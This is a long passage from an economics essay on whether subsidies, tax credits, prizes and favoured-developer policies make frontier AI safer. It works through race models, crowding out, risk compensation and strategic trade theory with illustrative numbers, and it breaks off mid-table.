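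The example may exaggerate the problem. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values to use in a one-industry version of the model. Their central answers implied that agents divert between 1 and 7 per cent of computing, far less than the 61 per cent at the software firms in the example. These answers are weak evidence, but there appear to be no better measurements of diversion across the economy.

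## Does subsidising safety research make frontier AI safer?

A tax on compute makes safety work more expensive unless the government can exempt the compute used for it. A subsidy for safety research avoids this problem, and it rewards developers for discoveries that make their rivals' models safer too. But the subsidy makes AI safer only if developers do research they would not have done anyway and don't respond to better safety methods by taking bigger risks.

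### Safety knowledge as a public good

Published safety research is a public good, because many people can use it at once and it is hard to keep from those who don't pay for it. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, gives the example of the three-point seat belt, which Volvo let its competitors copy in 1959. Most firms have less reason to share. A firm that invents a safety method gains by keeping it secret if the method wins customers, and otherwise has little reason to pay for it.

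A small example shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose that four developers each pay for all the harm their own models cause. One of them spends *S* million dollars on safety research and publishes the results, and the other three adopt them for free. The research cuts the expected harm from each developer's model by 4√*S* million dollars. The developer that pays for it gains

4√*S* − *S*,

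which is largest when *S* is 4. Society gains

16√*S* − *S*,

which is largest when *S* is 64. The developer therefore spends $4 million when $64 million would be best, and the four models together do $96 million more expected harm than they would at the best level. If developers paid for only a quarter of the harm they caused, the developer would spend just $250,000.

Actual spending is consistent with such a shortfall. The law article *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) reports that AI developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, but according to Arbel it gave the team only 1 or 2 per cent. Nobody knows what the right share would be, so these figures can't show how large a subsidy should be.

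### Will the money add to safety spending?

Suppose a developer with a budget of 100 spends 10 on safety and 90 on capability. The government gives it a grant of 5 for safety research. The developer could respond in several ways.

| Response to the grant | Total spent on safety | Total spent on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Add the whole grant to its safety spending | 15 | 90 |
| Divide the larger budget in the same proportions as before | 10.5 | 94.5 |
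| Cut its own safety spending by 5 | 10 | 95 |

In the last row the grant has completely crowded out the developer's own money, so the government has in effect subsidised capability research. A rule that the grant must go to safety would not prevent this, because the developer spends at least 5 on safety in every row. If the developer prefers to divide its budget in fixed proportions, the rule matters only when the grant exceeds about 11.

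The government does better if it pays part of the cost of each piece of research. If it covers a third of the cost and the developer still spends 10 of its own money, total safety spending rises to 15. The government again pays 5, but the developer now receives less if it does less research.

A subsidy can also limit crowding out by rewarding only increases in spending. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes a 25 per cent tax credit for developers that spend more on security research than they did the year before. If the developer in the example raised its spending from 10 to 15, the credit would cost the government 3.75 if it applied to the full amount and 1.25 if it applied only to the increase. But a developer that then kept its spending at 15 would get nothing the following year, while one that alternated between 10 and 15 could claim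 the credit every second year.

The Americans for Responsible Innovation memo also requires developers to publish their findings, which spreads the benefit to rivals. But its broad list of eligible research includes data privacy and protection against unauthorised access, which business customers already want. Developers would probably have done more of that work without a subsidy than of, say, research into whether a model is deceiving its users.

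Crowding out can also happen between organisations. In the public-good example, if a government laboratory spent $3 million on the research, the developer would cut its own spending from $4 million to $1 million. Total spending would stay at $4 million until the government spent more than that.

In Tsoy's model of an AI provider and its competing clients, the clients likewise do less safety work when the provider does more. The provider may do too little because its fees recover only part of what a safer model is worth to the clients. The clients could all gain by paying the provider to do more, but they don't because each negotiates its fee alone.

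Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription, captures half the gain in each negotiation, and must collect four times as much safety data to be twice as useful to its clients. Tsoy's formulas then imply that it will collect only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. A subsidy covering half the provider's costs would close this gap. But the clients' products would be no safer as long as the clients were still doing safety work themselves, because they would cut that work by an equivalent amount. The industry would save money because the provider would do the work once instead of each client repeating it.

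The same formulas imply that a fine that doubles what an accident costs a client improves safety as much as a subsidy that pays half the client's safety costs. If doubling the safety data halves avoidable accidents, either policy leads clients to use 41 per cent more data and have 29 per cent fewer such accidents.

An audit that enforces a minimum standard changes nothing if firms already meet that standard. A higher standard raises safety directly, and a moderate one for the provider can also raise the industry's profits by making the provider do work that the clients could not agree to pay for. A very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a supply chain in which a weak standard can reduce safety. Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes the difference to their simpler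 treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers only mistakes such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice, which embarrass the agency and so give it a reason to pay for safety. A developer has much less private incentive to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm strangers. A subsidy would then have less private spending to replace, so crowding out may be a smaller problem for research on catastrophic risks.

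### Safer methods and riskier releases

Even if a subsidy produces new safety research, developers may use the results to release models they would otherwise have held back. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show how this effect, called risk compensation, can outweigh the benefit of the research. They model two states racing to deploy a new technology, and note that technology companies can face similar pressures.

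In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state that waits may learn more, and it can deploy the technology without danger once it has fully mastered it.

The next table uses the values from one of their examples, in which one state starts ahead and losing the race is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. The weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. The first column shows the risk of the most powerful version, which safety research lowers.

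| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, but deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 3.7% |
| 19% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both deploy the most powerful version if the laggard catches up | 9.6% |
| 16% | Both always deploy their most powerful version | 17.1% |
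| 10% | Both always deploy their most powerful version | 10.7% |
| 5% | Both always deploy their most powerful version | 5.3% |

Research that cuts the risk from 22 to 16 per cent makes a disaster more than four times as likely. Further cuts then make a disaster less likely, because the states are already taking the greatest risk they can. But even at 5 per cent, a disaster is more likely than it was at 22 per cent.

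Stafford and colleagues find that this problem is less likely between bitter rivals, who would deploy the most powerful version anyway. For other cases, they suggest delaying the release of safety results until the results are good enough to make a large difference, or focusing safety research on the weaker version. In the second row of the table, cutting the weaker version's risk from 5 to 3 per cent would persuade the states to choose it when they are level. The chance of disaster would fall from 9.6 to 4.9 per cent.

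Some AI developers are in a similar position. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, a partial improvement in safeguards might have changed its decision. Users would have gained from an earlier release, so it would not necessarily have been a mistake. Stafford and colleagues measure only the chance of disaster, so their results leave out this gain. A harm tax would make the developer weigh the remaining danger against the gain to users, but a research subsidy alone would not.

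Some safety research also makes models more capable. In the notation used earlier for the compute tax, *θ* is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 per cent. If a new method improves safety by 1 per cent at a given level of performance, but also raises performance by *μ* per cent, the net change in safety is about

1 − *θμ* per cent.

When *θ* is 1.5, the method makes AI safer only if *μ* is below two-thirds. A government might struggle to identify methods that fail this test because, as Arbel notes, scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. A developer could then receive a subsidy just for making its AI more capable.

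Research that doesn't improve capability can still fail to make AI safer if developers don't use it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that without regulation only cautious developers will adopt new safety methods, and that reckless developers will take the lead if those methods slow the cautious ones down. This argument doesn't apply to methods that cost little or please customers, since even a reckless developer would want those. For costly methods, it suggests that governments should combine subsidies with a charge or a rule that makes every developer use them.

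### Rewarding safe developers or punishing unsafe ones

Subsidies reward developers for good conduct rather than punishing them for bad conduct, as harm taxes do. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) compare rewards and punishments in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, using an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful.

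Pairs of developers race for a large prize over many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost in each round and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances at a higher speed, *s*, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the prize is large, the developers as a group do better by being safe when the risk of disaster is above

1 − 1/*s*.

But safe development spreads through imitation only when the risk is above

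1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe developers are 50 per cent faster, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, the extra speed is worth the risk. Between the two thresholds, developers cut corners even though all would do better if nobody did. Above 78 per cent, they choose safety without help.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers give up some of their own speed to influence others. They can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting its misconduct, or reward a safe one by speeding it up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff.

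Punishment works under more conditions than reward does. If it is strong enough to stop an unsafe rival completely, it favours safety throughout the risk range from 33 to 78 per cent, even if the punisher loses as much speed as its rival. A reward helps only if it adds more speed than the giver gives up. If giving up 1.5 units of speed adds 3 to a safe rival's speed, a developer that gives such rewards can compete successfully with unsafe ones whenever the risk is above 44 per cent. At a risk of 75 per cent, rewards of this size leave fewer unsafe developers than equally strong punishments do.

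When the risk is below 33 per cent, however, punishment that is effective and burdens the punisher little makes developers too cautious. Punishers win more often because they greatly slow their unsafe rivals, and other developers copy them, although everyone would do better by moving fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards do not cause it, because safe developers that accept rewards without giving any do better than those that give them, so rewards die out and developers go back to the faster method. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, while punishment may work better once the danger is clearly high.

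This advantage may not apply to a government subsidy. Rewards disappear in the model because competing developers pay for them, but a government can keep paying from taxes. A large enough subsidy could keep developers on the slow method even when the risk was low. Han and colleagues also leave out harm to outsiders. If a disaster harmed outsiders by as much as the developer had hoped to win, the lower threshold would fall from 33 to 17 per cent, and some of what looks like over-regulation would be worthwhile.

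*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a later overview by the same research group, repeats the warning that unconditional punishment can reduce welfare in a short race. It says only the middle range of risk requires regulation, so a government would have to know which range applied before it could follow that advice.

### Why a research subsidy came last in climate policy

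Climate policy offers a comparison with numbers based on a real industry. In *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, Fischer and Newell (2008) calculated what different policies would cost if each cut carbon emissions from American electricity by 4.8 per cent. Their model has a five-year first stage, when firms can invest in research, and a 20-year second stage, when they benefit from it.

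| Policy | Cost relative to an emissions price | Emissions cut in the first five years | Emissions cut in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions price | 1.00 | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Emissions performance standard | 1.41 | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Tax on electricity from fossil fuels | 1.61 | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| Required share of renewable energy | 2.04 | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Subsidy for producing renewable energy | 2.47 | 2.9% | 5.3% |
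| Subsidy for renewable energy research | 12.49 | 0.4% | 5.9% |

Before counting the benefits to the climate, the emissions price, which is a harm tax, costs society $240 million a year, compared with $2.9 billion for the research subsidy. The subsidy does almost nothing for five years and gives nobody a reason to save electricity or switch from coal to gas. It therefore has to cut emissions entirely by making renewable energy cheap enough to replace fossil fuels, which takes a subsidy of 88 per cent and about 40 times as much research.

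The research subsidy still ranked last in all 11 of Fischer and Newell's alternative scenarios, although its cost varied from 3.5 to 44 times that of the emissions price. But it is useful alongside an emissions price. When they combined a lower emissions price with a 50 per cent research subsidy and a small production subsidy, the same cut in emissions produced a net gain of $40 million a year. Most of that improvement came from the research subsidy, which corrected a separate market failure because firms in the model capture only half the value of their discoveries.

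Part of the reason for the poor ranking also applies to AI. Developers can already reduce harm by testing models for longer or releasing them to fewer people. A harm tax would encourage these steps immediately, but a research subsidy would not. Without a charge for harm, developers will adopt a new safety method only if it is cheap or improves their products, just as power companies in the model switch to renewable energy only when it costs less.

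Other differences strengthen the case for subsidising AI safety research. Power companies in 2008 could replace coal with gas, but AI developers can't reliably remove some dangers at any price, such as a hidden behaviour whose trigger they don't know. In such cases, a harm tax can reduce the danger only by leading developers to limit or delay the model. Waiting for research results may also matter less if most of the harm would come from future models. Fischer and Newell say that research policy probably matters more for breakthroughs than for the gradual improvements they studied. Their scenarios support this to some extent, since the relative cost of the subsidy falls to 4.5 when research is more productive and to 3.5 when firms capture only a quarter of its value.

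Fischer and Newell also assume perfect competition. When firms have market power, a payment for verified safety can do better than a harm tax, as in the earlier example with two AI firms. That payment rewarded safer models rather than research spending, so the example does not contradict their result. Their ranking is strong evidence against relying on research subsidies alone, but it tells us little about how much research governments should fund.

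### Grants, prizes and public laboratories

A government can pay for research as it happens, offer a prize for results, or do the research itself. The table compares these options in the public-good example, where the best amount of research is $64 million. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Research by the developer | Research by the government | Public money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
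| None | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Small public laboratory | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Large public laboratory | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| Subsidy of 75 per cent of research costs | 64 | 0 | 48 |
| Prize equal to the harm prevented in rivals' models | 64 | 0 | 96 |

The subsidy achieves the best level of safety research at the lowest cost to taxpayers, because the developer still pays a quarter of the bill. But it depends on the government being able to tell safety research from other work. It also funds projects whether or not they succeed, which may be right when the government wants developers to try risky ideas.

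The prize costs more because it pays for all the harm prevented, including the part that the developer would have prevented anyway. If the government paid only for improvements beyond that point, the prize would cost $72 million. The advantage of the prize is that the government doesn't have to inspect the developer's accounts, and the developer gains nothing by relabelling capability research as safety research unless that research also wins the prize. The government can also make publication a condition of the prize.

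However, a prize needs a reliable test, and none exists for some of the most serious dangers. If test scores rise with general capability, the prize rewards the most capable model. Whoever does the research also has to pay for it in advance, which favours large firms over universities.

Arbel suggests prizes that mainly confer prestige, such as a presidential medal for about three organisations a year and a public ranking of developers by safety. He points to the Baldrige award for quality in American business, which carries no money. An analysis commissioned by the National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that the award's benefits were about 820 times its costs. Arbel argues that developers could not easily fake the achievements needed to win such honours. But a public ranking would depend on the same imperfect benchmarks as a cash prize.

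A public laboratory can publish everything and work on problems that no developer would profit from solving. It also doesn't need to rely on developers' descriptions of their own research. But if it works on problems that developers would have solved themselves, it mostly replaces their spending (second row of the table), so it would add most where they currently do least. It may also need access to their latest models, and it can't make them use what it discovers.

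### A tax credit for safety research

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a combination of tax incentives for the United States. They argue that politicians see ordinary safety regulation as a handicap for American firms in competition with China, and that a tax incentive can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. The proposal has three parts:

- a tax credit for AI safety research
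- a tax incentive for customers who buy secure AI products
- a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects.

Arbel compares the research credit to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. These companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed what they spent it on, and regulators approved hundreds of new drugs for rare diseases in the following decades. He expects a safety credit to influence how research directors assign their next engineers or chips.

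That is a good argument for a credit over a fixed grant, since a credit makes each extra piece of safety research cheaper. Arbel is less convincing when he dismisses the risk that developers will divert the money. He argues that they already have strong incentives to invest in capability and would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes for a modest subsidy. But crowding out doesn't require a scheme, because the developer in the earlier example can claim a credit for its existing safety research and spend the savings on capability without breaking any rules.

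A tax credit for customers may be a stronger incentive than one for safety research. Arbel's example is a 10 per cent credit on each token that a business buys from a certified model. If a developer had $10 billion in eligible sales, its customers would receive up to $1 billion a year, while a 25 per cent credit on $200 million of safety research would be worth $50 million. The customer credit would also give foreign developers who want to sell to American businesses a reason to seek certification.

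Such a credit is a production subsidy that only certified models can receive, so it could both increase AI use and reward safety. It would also be expensive, and if certification were easy, most of the money would go to models that developers had not made any safer. Arbel would start with basic requirements and update them once or twice a year as safety methods improved.

The third part resembles a harm tax, but its size depends on which tax benefits the government could take back. A developer that spent $200 million on safety and could lose only the 25 per cent credit would risk $50 million, which is little compared with the possible harm from a frontier model. A developer that did less safety research would risk even less, because it would have claimed a smaller credit. The government could avoid this problem by also taking back the developer's ordinary research tax benefits, which grow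 with its spending on capability.

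## Can subsidising production, or one chosen developer, improve safety?

The tax credit for certified models is unusual among production subsidies because developers have to earn it. Paying part of every developer's computing bill mainly changes how much AI people use. Giving cheap computing to just one developer also changes who is likely to win a race.

### A subsidy open to every developer

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* models one provider that serves two client firms, such as makers of legal assistants. Each client pays the provider to train its model further on the client's own data, and pays again whenever a customer uses the result. If the government covers a share of the provider's computing costs for this extra training, the provider charges less for it, the clients use more data, and their products improve. Consumers always gain, but their gain exceeds the cost of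 the subsidy only if computing and data preparation are cheap and the subsidy rate is not too high.

This example uses invented numbers to show the limits. Two clients serve separate customers. A client that trains on *V* units of data and charges *p* dollars sells 10 + *V* − *p* units. Preparing the data costs the client 0.3*V*² dollars, and computing costs the provider *cV*² dollars, where *c* is 0.2 if compute is cheap and 0.8 if it is expensive. The table applies the paper's formulas and gives amounts in dollars.

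| Compute | Share subsidised | Consumers' gain | Cost of subsidy | Consumers' gain minus cost | Welfare gain, counting profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 25% | 11.8 | 10.0 | +1.8 | +13.2 |
| Cheap | 50% | 32.1 | 31.3 | +0.9 | +30.4 |
| Cheap | 75% | 72.9 | 83.3 | −10.4 | +52.1 |
| Expensive | 25% | 3.2 | 5.1 | −1.9 | +2.6 |
| Expensive | 50% | 9.9 | 20.0 | −10.1 | +2.7 |
| Expensive | 75% | 29.3 | 83.3 | −54.0 | −20.1 |

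The paper's measure of a subsidy is consumers' gain minus the subsidy's cost, which leaves out the firms' profits. If profits are included, the subsidy raises welfare in five of the six rows, because market power had kept use too low. It still raises welfare in four rows if raising a dollar of public money costs society $1.30.

The clients also gain in this example, but they can lose if they compete for the same customers and compute is expensive. The subsidy leads both clients to train on more data, which raises their preparation costs, and the provider charges them more for each use.

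*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* examines how a subsidy changes a developer's openness, meaning the information, tools and rights it gives clients for adapting its model. Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, but also makes it easier for a client to switch to a rival later. Experience with the model makes switching harder, because much of what a client learns is useless with another model. If this learning effect is strong, the developer charges a low fee at first to build the client's experience. A subsidy increases use at any given fee, so it can make a high fee more profitable.

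The next table uses the paper's illustrative values, with a subsidy of $0.50 per unit of use. Fees and openness are for the first of two periods, and total use covers both.

| Strength of learning | Subsidy | Developer's fee | Client pays | Openness (at most 1.5) | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | None | $2.50 | $2.50 | 0.08 | 7.0 |
| 0.060 | $0.50 | $2.50 | $2.00 | 1.50 | 18.4 |
| 0.185 | None | $0.80 | $0.80 | 0.64 | 12.0 |
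| 0.185 | $0.50 | $2.50 | $2.00 | 0.38 | 10.2 |

With weaker learning, the subsidy leads the developer to open its model fully and let the client leave in the second period. A rival's model is then cheap to adapt, and use more than doubles. With stronger learning, the developer responds to a 50-cent subsidy by raising its fee by $1.70 and becoming less open. Welfare falls from 77.6 to 69.1, and the paper's welfare measure leaves out the subsidy's cost of another 5.1.

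This harmful response occurs only under a narrow range of conditions. At these values, the strength of learning must be between 0.180 and 0.187, while the model allows it to be as high as about 0.25. A government could require subsidised developers to limit their fees, but the developers could then reduce openness instead. The paper suggests considering conditions on both fees and openness, but does not show that they would work.

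Neither of these models includes catastrophic harm, so neither can show that a subsidy makes AI safer, and including it could reverse their conclusions. In the first example, a 25 per cent subsidy for cheap compute increases sales by 1.7 units, so it would lower welfare if each extra unit caused more than about $8 of external harm. Greater openness can also be dangerous if it means releasing an AI model for anyone to download, because the developer can't fully withdraw it afterwards.

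Whether subsidising production raises or lowers catastrophic risk depends on *θ*, the strength of the safety-performance trade-off. In the earlier compute-tax example, two identical developers faced a combined 19.0 per cent risk of disaster. Halving the price of compute for both would lower the risk to 17.2 per cent if *θ* is 0.5, but raise it to 20.1 per cent if *θ* is 1.5.

### A subsidy for one developer

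The race model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* also lets a government charge each developer a different price for compute. In this model, a large enough subsidy to one firm can nearly eliminate the risk of disaster. Its rivals can then barely compete, so the subsidised firm needs to spend less on performance and can use its cheap compute for safety.

A smaller subsidy can have the opposite effect. One of the paper's graphs shows what happens as one firm's compute price gradually falls while the other's stays at 1. Unless *θ* is low, the chance of a safe outcome first falls, then rises towards certainty.

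The table shows what this would cost in the earlier two-firm example if *θ* is 1.5, the prize is $100 billion and a disaster costs each firm $50 billion.

| Discount on compute for one firm | Its chance of winning | Risk of disaster | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 19.0% | 0 |
| 67% | 60% | 19.3% | $15 billion |
| 91% | 70% | 18.5% | $64 billion |
| 98.5% | 80% | 15.9% | $310 billion |
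| 99.9% | 90% | 10.6% | $3.6 trillion |

With a 98.5 per cent discount, the favoured firm uses 86 per cent of its compute for safety, up from half at full price. But the government pays three times the value of the prize to cut the risk by about three percentage points. In the same example, a tax on capability compute combined with a credit for safety compute lowers the risk to 13.5 per cent at almost no public cost. The finding about very large subsidies is therefore a poor guide to any subsidy a government could afford.

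The finding also assumes that the prize is fixed. Jensen and colleagues note that it does not strictly hold if firms value better performance for its own sake, for example because they want advanced AI sooner. The favoured firm would then keep spending on performance after its rivals had fallen behind.

### Helping the more productive firm

If the government can afford only a moderate subsidy, it matters which firm receives it. Jensen and colleagues compare two firms, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same capability compute. In their graphs, the subsidised firm pays half price.

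When *θ* is high, safety reduces performance so much that both firms are reluctant to spend on it. Subsidising the more productive firm widens its lead, so it feels less pressure and can spend more on safety, whereas subsidising its rival narrows the gap and leads both firms to skimp on safety. When *θ* is moderately high, subsidising only the more productive firm is the safest policy in the graphs. At still higher values, subsidising neither firm is safer.

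When *θ* is low, both firms will invest in safety even in a close race. If either firm can cause a disaster, subsidising the leader then does harm by pushing its rival to cut corners, so helping the less productive firm is safer. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the rival's carelessness matters less, and helping the more productive firm is safer whenever *θ* is above −1. That covers nearly every plausible case, since a negative *θ* means that better performance makes safety easier.

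Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps but increased their own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were more than 80 per cent higher after a rival's unsafe choice. Participants also took fewer risks when ahead and more when behind.

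These results came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed. Participants chose unsafe development about equally often at maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for participants' first choices. The experiment therefore tentatively supports the idea that a subsidy for one firm can make its rival less careful. However, the participants were individuals playing a game, and their setbacks did not harm anybody else.

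### Helping the more cautious firm

A government might prefer to subsidise the developer that cares most about safety. Whether this works depends partly on why the developer is cautious.

One reason to subsidise a particular firm could be that it thinks safety is hard to achieve. In a graph by Jensen and colleagues, two firms are equally good at safety research, but only one knows how difficult safety is. The other overestimates what its safety spending achieves. If it overestimates only somewhat, subsidising it can be safer than subsidising the cautious firm. If it thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the cautious firm is always safer, because the overconfident firm would spend very little on safety and its rival's subsidy makes it less likely to win.

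This advantage of helping a much more cautious firm is reliable only if the winner is the only firm that can cause a disaster. If every firm can cause one, the overconfident firm remains dangerous even when it loses.

Another firm might be cautious because it would lose more in a disaster. In this case, Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising its less cautious rival is often safer. If the cautious firm gets the subsidy, the rival cuts safety to keep up, and the cautious firm's extra safety spending may not make up for that. A subsidised rival is under less pressure and can spend more on safety, while the cautious firm is less willing to cut safety in response.

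In one example, a disaster costs one firm twice as much as the other, and helping the less cautious firm is safer at every value of *θ* shown. In another, where compute produces more safety and less performance, helping the cautious firm is safer when *θ* is high.

*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a post that uses the same model, reaches a similar conclusion about charges. If a government has to charge one firm more for compute, it should usually choose the cautious one, because that firm will better protect its safety spending. This holds even if the cautious firm is also better at safety research. The main exception is when the cautious firm is also better at improving performance and *θ* is in a middle range. The government should then charge it less than the other firm.

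The post contrasts its model with *Racing to the precipice*, a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which only the developer of the most capable system can cause a disaster. There, a firm that cannot win drops out and does no harm. In the post's model, a firm that falls behind keeps competing and may take more risks. A government that wants to help a careful developer therefore needs to know whether the developer's rivals would drop out or take more risks.

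### Should a government choose a developer?

Choosing one developer could remove a large part of the reason to race. In Gan's model of three competing developers, a common rule on research speed greatly lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan calculates that removing the contest for the commercial prize, without the rule, would achieve more than 90 per cent of that reduction if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 69 per cent of it if the chance is 25 per cent. The firms also neglect the risk they impose on each other, and the contest's share of the reduction depends on whether he removes the contest before or after that neglect. Averaged over both orders, the share is 65 per cent in the first case and 44 per cent in the second.

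A government might end the contest by giving one developer a lead, but only if that lead is unbeatable. Gan also finds that when only one developer slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so making the favoured developer careful would achieve much less than a rule that applied to every developer.

The strongest objection is that a government may choose the wrong firm. Jensen and colleagues assume that it knows how productive and cautious each firm is, but real developers can hide this, and a subsidy gives them a reason to. In the two-firm example, each firm expects a net gain of about $23 billion before the government intervenes. If one firm gets a 67 per cent discount, it expects $31 billion and its rival $15 billion. Being chosen is therefore worth $16 billion, so a careless firm could profitably spend billions on looking careful. The subsidy would also cost the government $15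 billion and slightly raise the risk of disaster.

A developer with an unbeatable lead would also gain market power. In the earlier example where each AI task did $4 of harm, replacing two firms with one lowered welfare by only $0.28 million, because lower use also meant less harm. If the policy made the models harmless, the loss from monopoly would be $6.9 million. The government could limit the favoured firm's prices, but it would have to do so for as long as the lead lasted.

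Some of these problems shrink if the government pays for verified safety instead of choosing a firm by its reputation. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute. Any developer could apply, and a firm that only pretended to care about safety would gain nothing.

Such an offer can also reveal which firms are cautious. Suppose extra testing costs a developer $3 billion, including lost time. A cautious firm values the resulting drop in its risk of disaster at $2 billion, while a careless one values it at $0.5 billion. If the government offers $1.5 billion, only the cautious firm will accept. The government would have to offer more than $2.5 billion to persuade both.

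The smaller payment is enough if the careless firm is unlikely to win and only the winner is dangerous. If every firm can cause a catastrophe, the government may have to pay the larger amount, or impose a charge or a rule on firms that refuse. In either case, the government needs a reliable test of safety, as it would if it offered a prize.

A subsidy could also weaken the contest without choosing a winner, by rewarding developers for publishing their capability research immediately. Gan finds that if every developer did this, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. But developers would probably keep some research private or publish it late, and what they published would also reach foreign rivals.

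With the cautious public developer that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues propose, the government would not have to judge private firms' intentions. It would still have to make sure that its own developer stayed cautious once it was competing with those firms.

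## What changes when governments back rival developers?

A government that subsidises a developer may care less about safety than about beating a competitor abroad. If the United States and China each back their own developers, a subsidy in one country takes customers from firms in the other. The targeting principle is of little use here, because it ranks taxes and subsidies by how well they correct market failures, while these governments want to win profit from foreign firms. In the 1980s, economists developed a second body of trade theory for industries in which a few firms from different countries compete.

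### Taking profit from a foreign rival

Brander and Spencer (1984), in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, modelled two firms in different countries that sell the same product to buyers in a third. The numbers here are invented. Each firm chooses how many AI tasks to sell, and when they sell *Q* million in total, the price is 12 − *Q* dollars above the running cost. If the home government pays its firm *s* dollars per task and the rival government pays *r*, then in millions of tasks

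home sales = (12 + 2*s* − *r*)/3,

rival sales = (12 + 2*r* − *s*)/3.

A producing country's gain is its firm's profit minus the cost of the subsidy. Gains are in millions of dollars.

| Subsidy per task | Home country's gain | Rival country's gain | Buyers' gain | Tasks sold (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.00 | 16.00 | 32.00 | 8.0 |
| $3 from the home government only | 18.00 | 9.00 | 40.50 | 9.0 |
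| $2.40 from each government | 11.52 | 11.52 | 46.08 | 9.6 |

With the $3 subsidy, the home firm raises its sales from 4 million tasks to 6 million, and the rival firm cuts its sales to 3 million. The markup per task falls from $4 to $3, but the home firm earns it on 2 million more tasks.

The subsidy achieves this by making 6 million tasks the home firm's most profitable choice. Without it, the firm could announce that it would sell 6 million, but the rival would have no reason to believe the announcement, because if the rival cut back to 3 million, the home firm would earn most by selling 4.5 million.

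The rival government can also subsidise. When both do, each country is worse off than if neither had, but if one government stopped alone, its country's gain would fall further, from 11.52 to 10.24. Brander and Spencer conclude that the exporting countries have good reason to agree to limit subsidies, but that each would then be tempted to cheat. Buyers gain more from the subsidies than the exporting countries lose, because market power had kept use too low.

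The case for acting alone depends heavily on the cost of raising tax money. The $3 subsidy costs taxpayers $18 million. If raising a dollar costs society $1.30, the extra cost is $5.4 million, which is more than the $2 million gain. The best subsidy would then be only 16 cents per task and would gain the country about $10,000.

Having more firms at home also weakens the case for a subsidy, as Brander and Spencer note. With two home firms and one foreign firm, the best subsidy in the example is zero. With three home firms, the best policy is a tax of $1 per task, because each home firm's extra sales lower the price the other two receive. Most frontier developers are American, so the United States may have a commercial reason to restrain them. Sales to American customers weaken that reason, because those customers gain from lower prices.

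### Adding external harm

Suppose that each task does *h* dollars of harm in the home country, whichever firm supplies it. The $3 subsidy raises world sales by 1 million tasks and home's net profit by $2 million, so it pays only if *h* is below 2. A smaller subsidy causes less extra harm, and the best one is

*s* = 3 − 3*h*/4.

It falls to zero when the harm reaches $4 per task, and above that the best policy is a tax.

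A government that counts only harm at home will subsidise too readily. If each task does $1 of harm at home and $3 elsewhere, the $3 subsidy leaves the home country $1 million better off. But it leaves the world $500,000 worse off, because the extra use brings $3.5 million in gains and $4 million in harm.

The subsidy could also reduce harm if the home firm's models were much safer than the rival's. It adds 2 million home tasks and removes 1 million rival tasks, so total harm falls if a rival task does more than twice as much harm as a home one. A government that wants to justify a subsidy on safety grounds therefore has to show that the home firm's models are much safer.

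### When a tax wins more profit than a subsidy

These results depend on the firms competing on quantity. Eaton and Grossman (1986), in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, found that a tax is generally the best national policy when the firms compete on price.

Suppose the two firms sell slightly different models. Each firm's sales, in millions of tasks, equal 4.8 minus its own markup plus 0.8 times its rival's markup. The table shows what happens when only the home government acts. The gains, in millions of dollars, include tax revenue.

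| Home policy per task | Home markup | Rival markup | Home country's gain | Rival country's gain | Tasks sold (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of $1.68 | $3.00 | $3.60 | 14.04 | 12.96 | 8.28 |
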